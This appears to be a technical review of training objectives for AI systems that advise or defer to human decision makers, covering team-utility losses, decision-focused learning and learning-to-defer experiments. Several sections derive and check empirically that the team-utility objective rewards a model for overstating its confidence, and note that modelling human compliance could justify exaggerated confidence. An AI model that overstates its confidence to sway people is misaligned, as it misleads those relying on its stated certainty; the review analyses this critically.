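Gains were larger on every dataset when the person was 80% accurate than when the person was always right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a less accurate person accepts more advice, so a better model can help in more cases. The withdrawal on Fico also disappeared. A person who is 80% accurate has an expected utility of only 0.10 alone, compared with 0.39 for the team with the retrained model. But with a lower threshold for accepting advice, there are also more cases where the formula rewards a model for overstating its confidence, which may account for part of the larger gains.

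The effect of a larger penalty for mistakes, $b$, is less clear. Bansal and colleagues conclude that gains diminish on most datasets as $b$ rises, which makes sense because the accept region shrinks, but in their results the gain was smaller at $b=5$ than at $b=1$ on only three of the six datasets. On German it grew from zero at $b=1$ to 0.118 at $b=5$. The log-loss model there had an expected utility of 0.367 at $b=5$, well below the 0.50 that the person achieves alone, which left much room for improvement. Retraining raised it to 0.485, still below 0.50. A model that always reported low confidence would have scored higher, so training had not found the best solution to its own objective.

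In the 2020 version, they also looked for properties of the data that would predict a gain. Balancing the two classes in the German data raised the neural network's gain from 0.003 to 0.024 but lowered the linear model's from 0.009 to 0.004. The number of input features didn't correlate with the gain either. A developer can't yet tell from the dataset whether this kind of training will be worth doing.

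### Relaxing the assumptions

Because of the assumption of uniform accuracy, training doesn't reward the model for specialising in cases that the person finds hard. Suppose a person is right on 95% of one kind of case and 65% of another, with the two kinds equally common. Their average accuracy is 80%, so with $b=1$ and $k=0.5$ the formula gives a single threshold of 55%. The right thresholds are 70% for the first kind and 40% for the second. If the model is 60% confident on a case of the first kind, accepting is worth 0.20 and solving is worth 0.40, but under the formula's 55% threshold the person should accept.

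Mahmood and colleagues object to this assumption and to that of rationality. In their model, people accept the AI's answer when they have little confidence in their own, and otherwise ignore it. The AI's stated confidence plays no part. This makes training much simpler. The developer keeps an ordinary loss, such as log-loss, and multiplies each training case by a weight:

$$w_i = 1-F(C_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the person's confidence in their own answer to case $i$, and $F(C_i)$ is the probability that their threshold for ignoring the AI is below $C_i$. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight is $1-C_i$, so a case where the person is 60% confident counts four times as much as one where they are 90% confident. Unlike the weights Bansal and colleagues considered, these depend only on the person, so the developer can compute them before training.

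Mahmood and colleagues tested the weights in a simulation with 100,000 invented college applicants, in which the simulated person judged one group with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. When the weights matched the distribution of thresholds, teams were more accurate with the weighted model than with an ordinary one for all five distributions tested. Mismatched weights usually helped too, but not when most people's thresholds were very low or very high. Mahmood and colleagues also report significant gains in experiments with real people, which Bansal and colleagues had called for but not run.

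Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, replace the accept threshold with a fitted estimate of how likely a particular person is to accept advice that contradicts them, given that person's confidence and the AI's. Their objective also accounts for how likely the person is to be right without help, and it includes a penalty for the time people spend on advice they disagree with. Bansal and colleagues include no such penalty, so a model that has withdrawn can keep showing useless recommendations without lowering its score. Wolczynski and colleagues' system withholds advice on any case where the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, so it can withdraw from some cases and still help with the rest. They tested it on real datasets but simulated how people respond to advice.

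Researchers have also questioned the assumption that people take stated confidence at face value. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* showed that calibrated confidence may not be enough for a rational person with private information, but that such a person can decide optimally if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's confidence in their own judgement. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) call the earlier work a promising proof of concept that rests on strong assumptions, and they model acceptance as a probability that depends on trust.

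More realistic assumptions require more data about people. Bansal and colleagues need only three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $k$. Mahmood and colleagues need to know or predict the person's confidence on every training case, and Wolczynski and colleagues also need a record of which advice the person accepted.

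## Why team utility is hard to optimise

Bansal and colleagues had trouble training a model to maximise team utility even with the simplest model of the human, a person with one accuracy and one accept threshold. This was partly because the gradient was flat on many cases, and partly because a model can raise its calculated expected utility by overstating its confidence.

### Where the gradient disappears

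When Bansal and colleagues started training from random weights, the loss never fell. A model with random weights has low confidence in every prediction, so the simulated person solves every case, and small changes to the model don't change the team's utility. They therefore trained each model on log-loss first.

The expected-utility loss is also nearly flat on the model's worst mistakes, where the probability $p$ given to the true answer is close to 0. For a yes-or-no question, a classifier computes a raw score and converts it into a probability. The gradient with respect to that score determines how strongly training corrects a mistake. For log-loss, the gradient has size $1-p$. For expected utility with a mistake penalty of $b=1$, it has size $2p(1-p)$ in the accept region and zero in the solve region.

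| Probability given to the true answer | Person's choice | Push from log-loss | Push from expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | accept | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | accept | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | solve | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.60 | solve | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | accept | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | accept | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the first row the model is 98% confident in a wrong answer, and log-loss pushes about 25 times as hard to correct it.

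Expected utility also jumps at the threshold. If the model lowers its confidence in a wrong answer from 76% to 74%, the person solves the case and expected utility rises from -0.52 to 0.50. The slope on either side does not reflect this gain. Once confidence drops below 75%, there is no gradient to raise it again, even if the model would be right on similar cases. This may partly explain why the Fico and recidivism models ended up leaving every case to the person.

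### Local minima and the auxiliary loss

Starting from the log-loss model limits what training can find. In the 2020 version of the paper, wherever utility did not improve, the retrained model made the same predictions as the log-loss model. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the log-loss solution may be a local minimum of the new loss. Switching to Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, did not help. Because Bansal and colleagues did not know the best achievable utility, they could not tell whether the real datasets left no room for improvement or training had failed to find it.

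An exhaustive search on Scenario1 shows that gradient descent can fall well short of the best linear classifier, reaching an expected utility of 0.626 when 0.752 was possible. But the classifier with the lowest log-loss was already within 0.045 of the best one, so even the best classifier would have improved on it only slightly, and local minima were not the only obstacle to a large gain.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an auxiliary loss that equals log-loss in the accept region, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily, but is still constant in the solve region. It helped little. The 2020 version used a loss with the same shape, and neither kind of model gained more than 0.018 in utility on any of the four real datasets.

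Those 2020 gains appear to be in empirical utility, which is computed from actual right and wrong answers, because the 2020 log-loss baselines match the empirical figures in the later version. If so, the logarithm helped. The linear model's empirical utility rose by 0.165 on Scenario1 and barely changed on MIMIC with the logarithm, but rose by only 0.061 on Scenario1 and fell by 0.035 on MIMIC without it. This comparison is only rough, since the two versions differ in other details, such as the number of runs.

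### Why expected utility rewards overconfidence

On MIMIC, the linear model's expected utility rose while its empirical utility fell, so a better optimiser would not have helped. This difference can be explained from the published formula.

Take a yes-or-no question with $b=1$, and suppose the person accepts an answer that the model states with confidence $c$ and that is right with frequency $r$. When the answer is right, the formula gives $2c-1$. When it is wrong, the true answer had probability $1-c$, so the formula gives $1-2c$. The average is

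$$r(2c-1)+(1-r)(1-2c)=(2r-1)(2c-1)$$

Once the person accepts the answer, the model's exact confidence has no effect on their real payoff, which averages $2r-1$. The formula multiplies that payoff by $2c-1$, so the model can raise its score by moving $c$ towards 1 as long as it is right more often than wrong. The same is true for other penalties, where the score's slope with respect to $c$ is $(1+b)(2r-1)$.

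The table shows the average scores for an answer that is right 80% of the time, in the main setting, where the person always solves the task correctly but doing so takes 0.5 off the score.

| Confidence stated | Person's choice | Expected utility | Empirical utility | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | solve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.592 |
| 0.74 | solve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.510 |
| 0.80 (the truth) | accept | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
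| 0.90 | accept | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.545 |
| 1.00 | accept | 0.60 | 0.60 | infinite |

The true confidence has the lowest expected utility of the five, and certainty has the highest. The formula penalises confidence in answers that are usually wrong, but this is a much weaker property than the calibration Bansal and colleagues claim for it.

The formula in effect counts the same uncertainty twice. The average over outcomes already includes the 20% of answers that are wrong, and the factor $2c-1$ then discounts the payoff again. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines decision calibration, which requires the loss a decision maker expects from the predictions to match the loss they actually incur. A calibrated 80% meets this requirement, because the person expects a payoff of 0.60 and gets it, but the formula still gives the advice a lower score.

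Empirical utility is a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't have this fault. If the forecast is true, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected payoff, and no other forecast could lead them to a better one. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) states more generally that the payoff from responding optimally to a forecast is always a proper score, and that every proper score is the payoff of some decision task. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves the same equivalence and describes it as well known since at least Savage's work in 1971.

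But gradient descent cannot optimise empirical utility. In the table, utility is 0.60 for every confidence above the threshold and 0.50 for every confidence below it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Bansal and colleagues' formula has a slope in the accept region because it is not a proper scoring rule.

### Checking the derivation on MIMIC

If the derivation is right, retraining should make models overconfident. Bansal and colleagues plot reliability curves, which compare stated confidence with actual accuracy, but do not say in the text whether the retrained models became overconfident or underconfident. The reported utilities are enough to determine this for the linear model on MIMIC.

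| | Log-loss model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| Empirical utility | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Gap | 0.106 | 0.005 |

For a calibrated model, each accepted answer contributes $2(1-r)(2r-1)$ to the gap on average. Since $r$ is at least 0.75 in the accept region, the contribution is at least $1-r$, the chance that the answer is wrong. The gap is therefore at least the share of all cases in which the person accepts a wrong answer. If the retrained model were calibrated, that share would be at most 0.5%.

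The actual share was larger. If the person accepts the model's answer in a share $s$ of cases and is wrong in a share $e$ of all cases, empirical utility is $0.5+0.5s-2e$. The original model's utility of 0.800 therefore means that the person accepted at least 60% of its answers. Retraining made low confidence rarer on this dataset, so the person accepted at least as many answers afterwards. The retrained model's utility of 0.765 then requires $e$ to be at least 1.75%, more than three times what calibration would allow. The retrained model was therefore overconfident, as the derivation predicts, while the original model's figures are compatible with good calibration.

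### Decision-focused learning

Researchers who train predictors for optimisation software face the same flatness, even with no person involved. A delivery company might predict travel times and have software choose the fastest route. Small changes in the predictions usually leave the route unchanged, but occasionally one switches it. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) describes the decision as piecewise constant, with gradients that are zero almost everywhere.

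Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), an early example, reports that this often improved decisions even though the predictions became less accurate by standard measures.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the loss as the extra cost of acting on the prediction. If $t$ is the list of true costs, $\hat t$ the predicted costs, $w^*(\hat t)$ the decision that looks best given the prediction, and $z^*(t)$ the lowest cost achievable, then

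$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat t,t)=t^\top w^*(\hat t)-z^*(t)$$

Elmachtoub and Grigas score a decision by its true cost, and contrast this with an earlier method that used the predicted cost. Expected team utility has a similar flaw, because it scores accepted advice by the model's own probabilities.

An example with two roads, whose travel times depend nonlinearly on one feature, illustrates the loss. Two straight lines fitted by least squares follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the software picks the slower road over a range of feature values. Lines fitted to the decisions match the data very poorly, but they cross in the right place and lead to no mistakes on the training data.

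Since this loss has no useful slope, Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a surrogate called SPO+:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat t,t)=\max_{w\in S}\,(t-2\hat t)^\top w+2\,\hat t^\top w^*(t)-z^*(t)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed decisions. SPO+ is never lower than the true loss, and it is convex in the prediction, so gradient methods can minimise it. Suppose road A actually takes 30 minutes and road B takes 40. SPO+ then simplifies to $\max(0,\,10-2d)$, where $d$ is the number of minutes by which the model predicts A to be faster.

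| Predicted minutes (A, B) | Road chosen | Minutes lost | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 35 | B | 10 | 16 |
| 36, 35 | B | 10 | 12 |
| 34, 35 | A | 0 | 8 |
| 30, 35 | A | 0 | 0 |

The first two predictions lead to the same bad decision, but SPO+ is lower for the second, which gives training a direction for improvement. Training with SPO+ continues to adjust the model after the decision is correct, until the model predicts that A is better by a safe margin.

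Elmachtoub and Grigas report that their framework's advantage generally grew as the model became less able to fit the true relationship. In their experiments, a linear model trained with SPO+ outperformed random forests even when that relationship was highly nonlinear. This is encouraging because the case for team utility is strongest when the model advising people has low capacity.

### Would SPO+ work for advice?

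For yes-or-no classification, SPO+ is identical to the hinge loss used in support vector machines. Bansal and colleagues had already considered such classifiers, and objected that a developer cannot put a task's payoffs directly into the hinge loss and that the output has no immediate meaning as a probability. SPO+ resolves only the first objection. The second still matters because a doctor who reads "80%" uses the number itself, whereas optimisation software only compares predicted costs and would make the same decision if all of them were doubled.

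SPO+ can also favour the wrong choice between accepting and solving. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ leads to the best decisions if the model can represent any pattern and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, with one best decision at the mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends the result to models that only come close to the minimum. Advice doesn't meet the original conditions, because it is either right or wrong and so its costs don't vary continuously.

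In the main setting, accepting beats solving by 0.5 when the advice is right and loses to it by 1.5 when the advice is wrong. Suppose a developer used SPO+ to train a prediction $d$ of how much better accepting is. The average loss would be

$$r\max(0,\;0.5-2d)+(1-r)\max(0,\;1.5+2d)$$

For advice that is right 60% of the time, the expected SPO+ loss is lowest at $d=0.25$, so the system would recommend accepting. But accepting is worth only 0.20 on average, while solving is worth 0.50. SPO+ recommends accepting whenever advice is right more than half the time, because its recommendation depends on how often accepting is better, not by how much. A system trained with squared error would do better here, because it would predict the average advantage of accepting, $2r-1.5$, which is positive only when the advice is right more than 75% of the time.

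Other surrogates may suit advice better. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, estimate the cost of a decision from how the best predicted cost changes when they nudge the prediction in the direction of the true costs. They prove that, with enough data, minimising their loss finds the best decisions available to the model, even if the model cannot fit the truth. The proof for SPO+ assumes the model can fit the truth, so it does not cover models with limited capacity. Wan and Liu's loss mainly speeds up training, because it avoids running optimisation software. That matters less when a person has only two options, since one comparison finds the better one.

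### Smoothing the person's choice

A developer can also smooth the decision itself. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) separates methods that replace the optimisation problem with a smoother one from methods that add random noise. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) adds noise to the predictions during training. If a model reports 70% and the noise has a standard deviation of five percentage points, the noisy report passes a 75% threshold about 16% of the time, so a small rise in confidence now changes the average result. More noise makes the loss smoother but less like the original loss. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) warns that the gradient can remain zero even after smoothing, and recommends minimising a surrogate loss instead.

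Some of the noise reflects how people actually behave. The irrational user that Bansal and colleagues describe also accepts some low-confidence advice. If this user chooses at random 20% of the time, they accept 10% of the low-confidence advice, and the solve region gains a slope one-ninth as steep as the accept region's. But a developer who keeps the same expected-utility formula will still reward overconfidence. Wolczynski and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the person accepts the advice and apply it to the actual loss from the person's final decision.

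Whether smoothing preserves propriety depends on how people differ. Suppose everyone has an effort cost of 0.5 but applies the 75% threshold erratically, and let $f(c)$ be the density of the thresholds they use at stated confidence $c$. If the advice is right with probability $r$, the slope of average empirical utility with respect to $c$ is $2f(c)(r-0.75)$. Training therefore pushes confidence up when the advice is right more than 75% of the time and down when it is right less often. This improves decisions but makes the stated confidence unreliable.

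Now suppose that people's effort costs really differ, and each person uses the threshold that is best for them. Someone with threshold $c$ gets $2c-1$ from solving, so the slope becomes

$$2f(c)\big[(2r-1)-(2c-1)\big]/2\,=\,2f(c)(r-c)$$

The slope is positive when the stated confidence is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero at $c=r$, so the model scores best when its stated confidence is accurate. The result is a tailored score of the kind Buja and colleagues studied, and it is still flat outside the range of thresholds that people use. Adding a small amount of log-loss would remove the flat regions and make the score strictly proper. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest a similar mixture of their loss with least squares, to avoid predictions that are very different from the data. These slopes are derived from the payoffs and have not been tested experimentally, but they suggest keeping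 some log-loss in the objective.

### When a person carries out the decision

Some recent work considers recommendations made to a person, who may not follow them exactly, instead of to software that always does. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers systems that recommend an acceleration to a driver, a thermostat setting to a household or an amount of irrigation to a farmer. It models the person's response as a probability distribution over actions, given the recommendation and the situation, and evaluates a recommendation by the response it produces. For example, if a driver brakes only 80% as hard as advised, the best recommendation is to brake harder than is actually needed. The same approach would justify overstating a model's confidence to someone who discounts machine advice.

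However, people may change how they respond. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) notes that most decision-focused learning assumes no other agent sees or reacts to the decision, and argues that dropping this assumption changes the problem qualitatively. The paper is about strategic games, but the concern also applies to advice. A doctor who notices that the model is right only 90% of the time when it reports 96% confidence can raise their threshold for accepting its advice. A model trained for the old threshold would then overstate its confidence without any benefit.

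A smooth loss may not be enough either. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to read chest X-rays as if pneumonia mattered 99 times as much as any other class. They used two methods. The first put this weight into the cross-entropy loss, and the second trained with ordinary cross-entropy and then adjusted the model's probabilities to reflect the weight. Both losses are smooth and convex. Averaged over five runs, the weighted loss on test data was 0.805 with the first method and 0.749 with the second. The second method also had a lower average weighted loss in the other six comparisons, which covered other chest conditions and everyday images. Its classifications were better in five of the seven comparisons and equally good in two, though most of these differences were small.

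Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a model learns from how it uses that knowledge. In a two-class version of the problem, a 99-to-1 weight turns a true risk of 5% into a prediction of 84%, and a true risk of 50% into 99%. Learning to tell patients with these two risks apart changes the weighted prediction by only 15 percentage points, so training rewards the model less for learning the difference. Expected team utility weakens the incentive further because it gives no reward for learning about cases the person will solve, even if the same features would help on cases where the person accepts the model's advice. However, Autor and colleagues tested high-capacity networks with fixed loss weights, and their experiments didn't involve people taking the networks' advice. Their results are a reason to try log-loss with later adjustment first when the model is large, but they don't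 rule out a gain from team utility when the model is too small to get every case right.

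## Training the model together with the rule for asking a person

Much of the difficulty with team utility comes from having to predict whether a person will accept the model's advice. A developer can avoid this by letting the system decide when to involve the person. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) studies a system that sees a case $x$ and either answers by itself or asks for a person's answer $h$ before giving its own. The team's score is the utility of the final answer, minus a penalty $c$ if the system asked. If a right answer is worth 1 and $c$ is 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

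The training data include a person's answer to every past case, so the developer can simulate asking a person without assuming how people respond to advice. But the developer still has to assume that people will answer as they did before, even though the deployed system will send them only the cases it selects.

### Fixed and joint training

The developer can train the model alone and then fit the asking rule to the finished model, which Wilder and colleagues call the fixed approach, or fit both at once, which is joint training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) calls these two-stage and one-stage. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and credits Madras and colleagues with adding human experts' decisions to the cost. Wilder and colleagues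 had believed they were the first to train a model jointly with a policy for dividing tasks between people and machines.

The joint loss is

$$\ell\big(y,\;q\,h+(1-q)\,m\big)+c\,q$$

where $q$ is the probability of asking, $m$ is the model's prediction, and $h$ puts all its probability on the person's answer. The loss $\ell$ can be any standard one. If it is log-loss, the developer keeps log-loss but applies it to a blend of the two answers instead of to the model's own output.

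Suppose $q$ is 0.9, the person is right, and the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2. The blend gives the truth $0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.92$, for a log-loss of 0.08, compared with 1.61 for the model alone. The size of the gradient with respect to the model's probability is

$$\frac{1-q}{q+(1-q)\,m}=\frac{0.1}{0.92}\approx0.11$$

whereas ordinary log-loss gives $1/0.2=5$. Training now has little reason to correct the model on this case, so a low-capacity model can use its capacity on cases it will handle alone.

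If the person is wrong, the blend assigns the true answer a probability of only $0.1\times0.2=0.02$, and the gradient is $0.1/0.02=5$, the same as without a person. The model therefore still has to learn the cases that people get wrong, even where the system is currently likely to ask. Training also pushes $q$ down strongly on these cases.

Wilder and colleagues first considered a more direct loss, which averages the loss after asking and the loss without asking, weighted by $q$. This loss often made training unstable, and it also lacks this useful property, as the gradients for the same example show.

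| Loss | Gradient if the person is right | Gradient if the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on the model alone | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted average of the two losses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-loss on the blend | 0.11 | 5 |

The running system can't ask a person 90% of a question, so it needs a rule for turning $q$ into a decision. It asks whenever

$$(1-q)\max(m)<q$$

where $\max(m)$ is the model's confidence in its top answer. With $q=0.4$, the system asks if the model is 60% confident, since $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, but answers alone if the model is 90% confident. When the rule says to ask, the person's answer is also the most probable one in the blend.

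After asking, the system adopts the person's answer. Wilder and colleagues found that this worked better than training another model to combine the answer with the rest of the case. This version is therefore a form of deferral, which wastes information when the person and the model have different facts. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is right. The model has one fact and the expert has the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. A model given the expert's fact as an extra input is always right.

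### Value of information

The second method of Wilder and colleagues does combine the two sources. It uses three networks, which estimate the true answer from the case, $p_\alpha(y|x)$, the person's likely answer, $p_\beta(h|x)$, and the true answer once the person's answer is known, $p_\gamma(y|x,h)$. In the fixed version, the developer trains each network separately and then calibrates it. The system can then compute the expected utility of its best answer without asking, and the expected utility if it asks:

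$$u_{\text{nq}}=\max_{\hat y}\sum_y p_\alpha(y|x)\,u(\hat y,y)$$

$$u_{\text{q}}=\sum_h p_\beta(h|x)\,\max_{\hat y}\sum_y p_\gamma(y|x,h)\,u(\hat y,y)\;-\;c$$

The system asks the person when $u_{\text{q}}$ is larger than the expected utility of deciding without asking. Leaving out the cost of asking, the difference between the two is the value of information, or how much the person's answer is expected to improve the decision.

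For example, suppose a tissue slide has a 30% chance of showing cancer. If the system doesn't ask a pathologist, its best answer is "no cancer", which is right 70% of the time. There is a 25% chance that the pathologist would report cancer, which would raise the probability of cancer to 90%. Otherwise it would fall to 10%. Either way, the final answer would be right 90% of the time. Asking therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.20, and the system should ask if the cost is lower than that.

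A person's opinion is useful only if it could change the system's answer. If missing a cancer and raising a false alarm are equally bad, and a person's report of cancer would raise the probability from 5% to only 40%, the system would still answer "no cancer". But if missing a cancer is twice as bad as a false alarm, the system should answer "cancer" whenever the probability is above one third, so the same opinion could be worth asking for.

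With unlimited data and capacity, the fixed version would already be optimal, so joint training can help only when the networks make errors. It fits all three networks to the decision they produce together, which requires smoothing the formula. Wilder and colleagues replace each maximum with an average that gives more weight to options with higher utility. They then set

$$q=\frac{e^{u_{\text{q}}}}{e^{u_{\text{q}}}+e^{u_{\text{nq}}}}$$

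and minimise $\ell\big(y,\;q\,p_\gamma+(1-q)\,p_\alpha\big)+c\,q$. They recalibrate the networks at intervals during training.

This smoothing is strong. For the slide with a 30% chance of cancer, the smoothed utilities are 0.54 without asking and 0.65 with asking, so $q$ is only 0.53. For any yes-or-no question scored by accuracy, the published formulas keep $q$ between 0.44 and 0.56. The probability of asking therefore does little to direct the model's capacity, and most of the effect must come from $p_\gamma$. For example, if $q$ is 0.5 and $p_\gamma$ assigns 0.9 to the true answer, the gradient on a $p_\alpha$ of 0.2 falls from 5 to 0.91. A developer could make $q$ more decisive by multiplying the utilities by a constant, but this would make the loss less smooth.

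### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes, with 10,000 cases for training and 4,000 for testing. One volunteer's answer served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the truth. The second task, CAMELYON16, used 127 slides of lymph node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer. Pathologists working under realistic time pressure gave the human answers, and a pathologist with unlimited time gave the true ones. Another 270 slides had no answers from the time-pressured panel, so Wilder and colleagues used them only to pretrain the models.

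The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss of the value-of-information models. Total loss is classification error plus a penalty for asking a person. The ranges cover penalties from 0 to 0.2, with all errors weighted equally.

| Task | Layers | Hidden units | Lowest reduction | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | none | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 2.13% | 9.02% | 14.0% |
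| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | -1.05% | 8.89% | 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 | none | -3.10% | 4.51% | 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 0.30% | 1.82% | 2.65% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 2.31% |

Wilder and colleagues write that the joint models "uniformly outperform or tie" the fixed ones, but joint training did slightly worse at some costs. The average of 0.03% may also be a misprint, because with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 2.31%, it would require results at 77 or more different costs.

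The comparison may be somewhat biased towards joint training. For each cost of asking a person, Wilder and colleagues trained joint models with several weightings of error against cost and reported the best one. They describe this selection only for the joint models, so part of joint training's gain could come from choosing among more versions.

Joint training changed what the models learned. On one class of galaxy, the jointly trained model made more errors than the fixed model when acting alone, but fewer when it could ask a volunteer. It also asked less often about the most common class, which was easy for it to classify, and more often about the harder classes.

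On CAMELYON16, Wilder and colleagues looked for slides that pathologists tended to misread. A region defined by two visual features contained 10% of the slides and over 68% of the human errors. The fixed model had an error rate of 0.29 in this region, while the joint model made no errors. In exchange, the joint model made more errors in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect.

This is the clearest illustration of complementarity in the paper, but the sample is very small. Ten percent of 127 slides is about 13, so an error rate of 0.29 is about four slides. Wilder and colleagues also found the region by searching for human errors, which tends to exaggerate how concentrated the errors are. The overall reduction in loss was only 2%. Some of the differences between value-of-information models on CAMELYON16 were not statistically significant, though those on Galaxy Zoo were.

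### What the shrinking gains imply

For the value-of-information models, most of the advantage of joint training disappeared when the networks had a second layer. This fits the earlier argument that a low-capacity model will make errors somewhere, and the training objective affects where. A developer with a powerful model and plenty of data can expect less benefit from joint training, and may do nearly as well by training each part separately with log-loss.

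On Galaxy Zoo, though, the first method, which blends the person's answer directly, produced a larger reduction for two-layer networks (29%) than for one-layer ones (10–15%). On CAMELYON16 it followed the expected pattern, with reductions of up to 20% for one layer, up to 15% for two layers with 20 hidden units, and none with 50 hidden units.

The right model capacity also depends on the amount of data, since a large network trained on 127 slides may learn accidental patterns. Wilder and colleagues note that developers often restrict capacity for this reason, so a method that helps simple models can still be useful in medicine.

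They also conclude that joint training helps more when some errors are worse than others. When they counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the first method's gain with the larger network rose from nothing to as much as 10%. The evidence from the value-of-information models is weaker. The average gain for these models rose only from 4.51% to 5.13% with one layer and from 1.82% to 1.91% with 20 hidden units. With 50 hidden units it rose from 0.03% to 1.70%, but the 0.03% is the doubtful figure.

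### Learning from logged decisions

Log-loss requires the right answer to each training case, and many organisations don't have it. A lender knows how much profit it made at the interest rate it offered, but not what it would have made at another rate. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) adapt joint training to such records in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, replacing log-loss with the reward that followed each decision.

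The difficulty is that past decisions were not random. Suppose a lender offered 80 of 100 similar customers a low rate and 20 a high rate, and the high rate earned an average reward of 0.6. To estimate the result of offering everyone the high rate, the method divides each reward by the probability of the decision that led to it, 0.2. The estimate is $20\times(0.6/0.2)/100=0.6$, as it should be. With this correction, the joint objective is to maximise

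$$\sum_i\left[d_i\,(r_i-C)+(1-d_i)\,\frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i|x_i)}\,r_i\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the probability of sending case $i$ to a person, $C$ is the cost of doing so, and $r_i$ is the reward that followed the recorded action $a_i$. The model chooses that action with probability $\pi$, and past decision makers chose it with estimated probability $\pi_0$. In the two-stage version, the developer fits $\pi$ first and then $d$.

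The correction requires that every action had some chance of being chosen, and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and its outcome. The second condition is a problem for human-AI teams because a main reason for asking a person is that they may know something the records don't include. For example, the condition fails if a loan officer acted on something they noticed in an interview that the file doesn't mention.

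The first condition fails when experts always make the same choice. For such cases, Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that the action nobody chose would have turned out worse. In a set of posts that annotators checked for hate speech, near-unanimous decisions were almost always right, and the assumption raised the joint system's total reward from 85 to 146 with half the data used for training. But if experts are consistently wrong, the system learns their mistake.

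Gao and colleagues tested joint training on datasets where the right answers are known, hiding the outcomes of the choices people didn't make. On Focus, a set of annotated scientific texts, the joint system earned 237.5 on about 300 test cases with an asking cost of 0.05, compared with 231.3 for the two-stage system and 235.3 for people alone. But it earned 239.7 when the cost was 0.10. The system trained at the higher cost would have earned at least that much at the lower one, so joint training fell short of the best solution at 0.05 by at least 2.2, the same amount by which it beat people alone.

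Joint training again helped more when the model had less capacity. On another dataset with real human labels, it scored 79.2 against 77.1 for two-stage training when the model had two hidden units, but only 86.4 against 86.3 when it had eight. The two methods tied on an image task with ResNet-18, a much larger network. Joint training did worse in some tests on hate speech and in some where the test cases differed systematically from the training cases.

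### Tests with pretrained models

In a more recent comparison, Pugnana and colleagues used DenseNet, a pretrained image network, on about 4,400 chest X-rays and simulated the expert's answers from physicians' annotations. Their system has a standard model, an enriched model that also receives the expert's input, and a rule for choosing between them. The sequential version trains the enriched model first and then fits the standard model and the rule together, so it does not test a standard model trained alone.

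When the expert only labeled cases as "healthy" or not, sequential and joint training performed about equally, and neither did much better than the expert. When the expert instead gave probabilities for four conditions, both improved, but the sequential version did badly if it had to handle at least half the cases without help, because it had learned to rely too much on the enriched model. Adding a penalty for asking during training improved its accuracy by up to about 16% and brought it close to the joint version. Much of joint training's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with a sequential version trained without that penalty.

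The joint version also replaced log-loss with $1-p(y)$ to obtain a theoretical guarantee about its best solution. This loss is the absolute error, which rewards extreme probabilities, so a developer who wants to show people the model's confidence would have to calibrate it afterwards.

Work on language models suggests that the rule for asking deserves attention even when the model's answers stay the same. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could answer a question themselves or give up some of their score to consult an expert. When even a right expert answer would score less than a wrong answer of their own, all seven still consulted the expert, on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions depending on the model.

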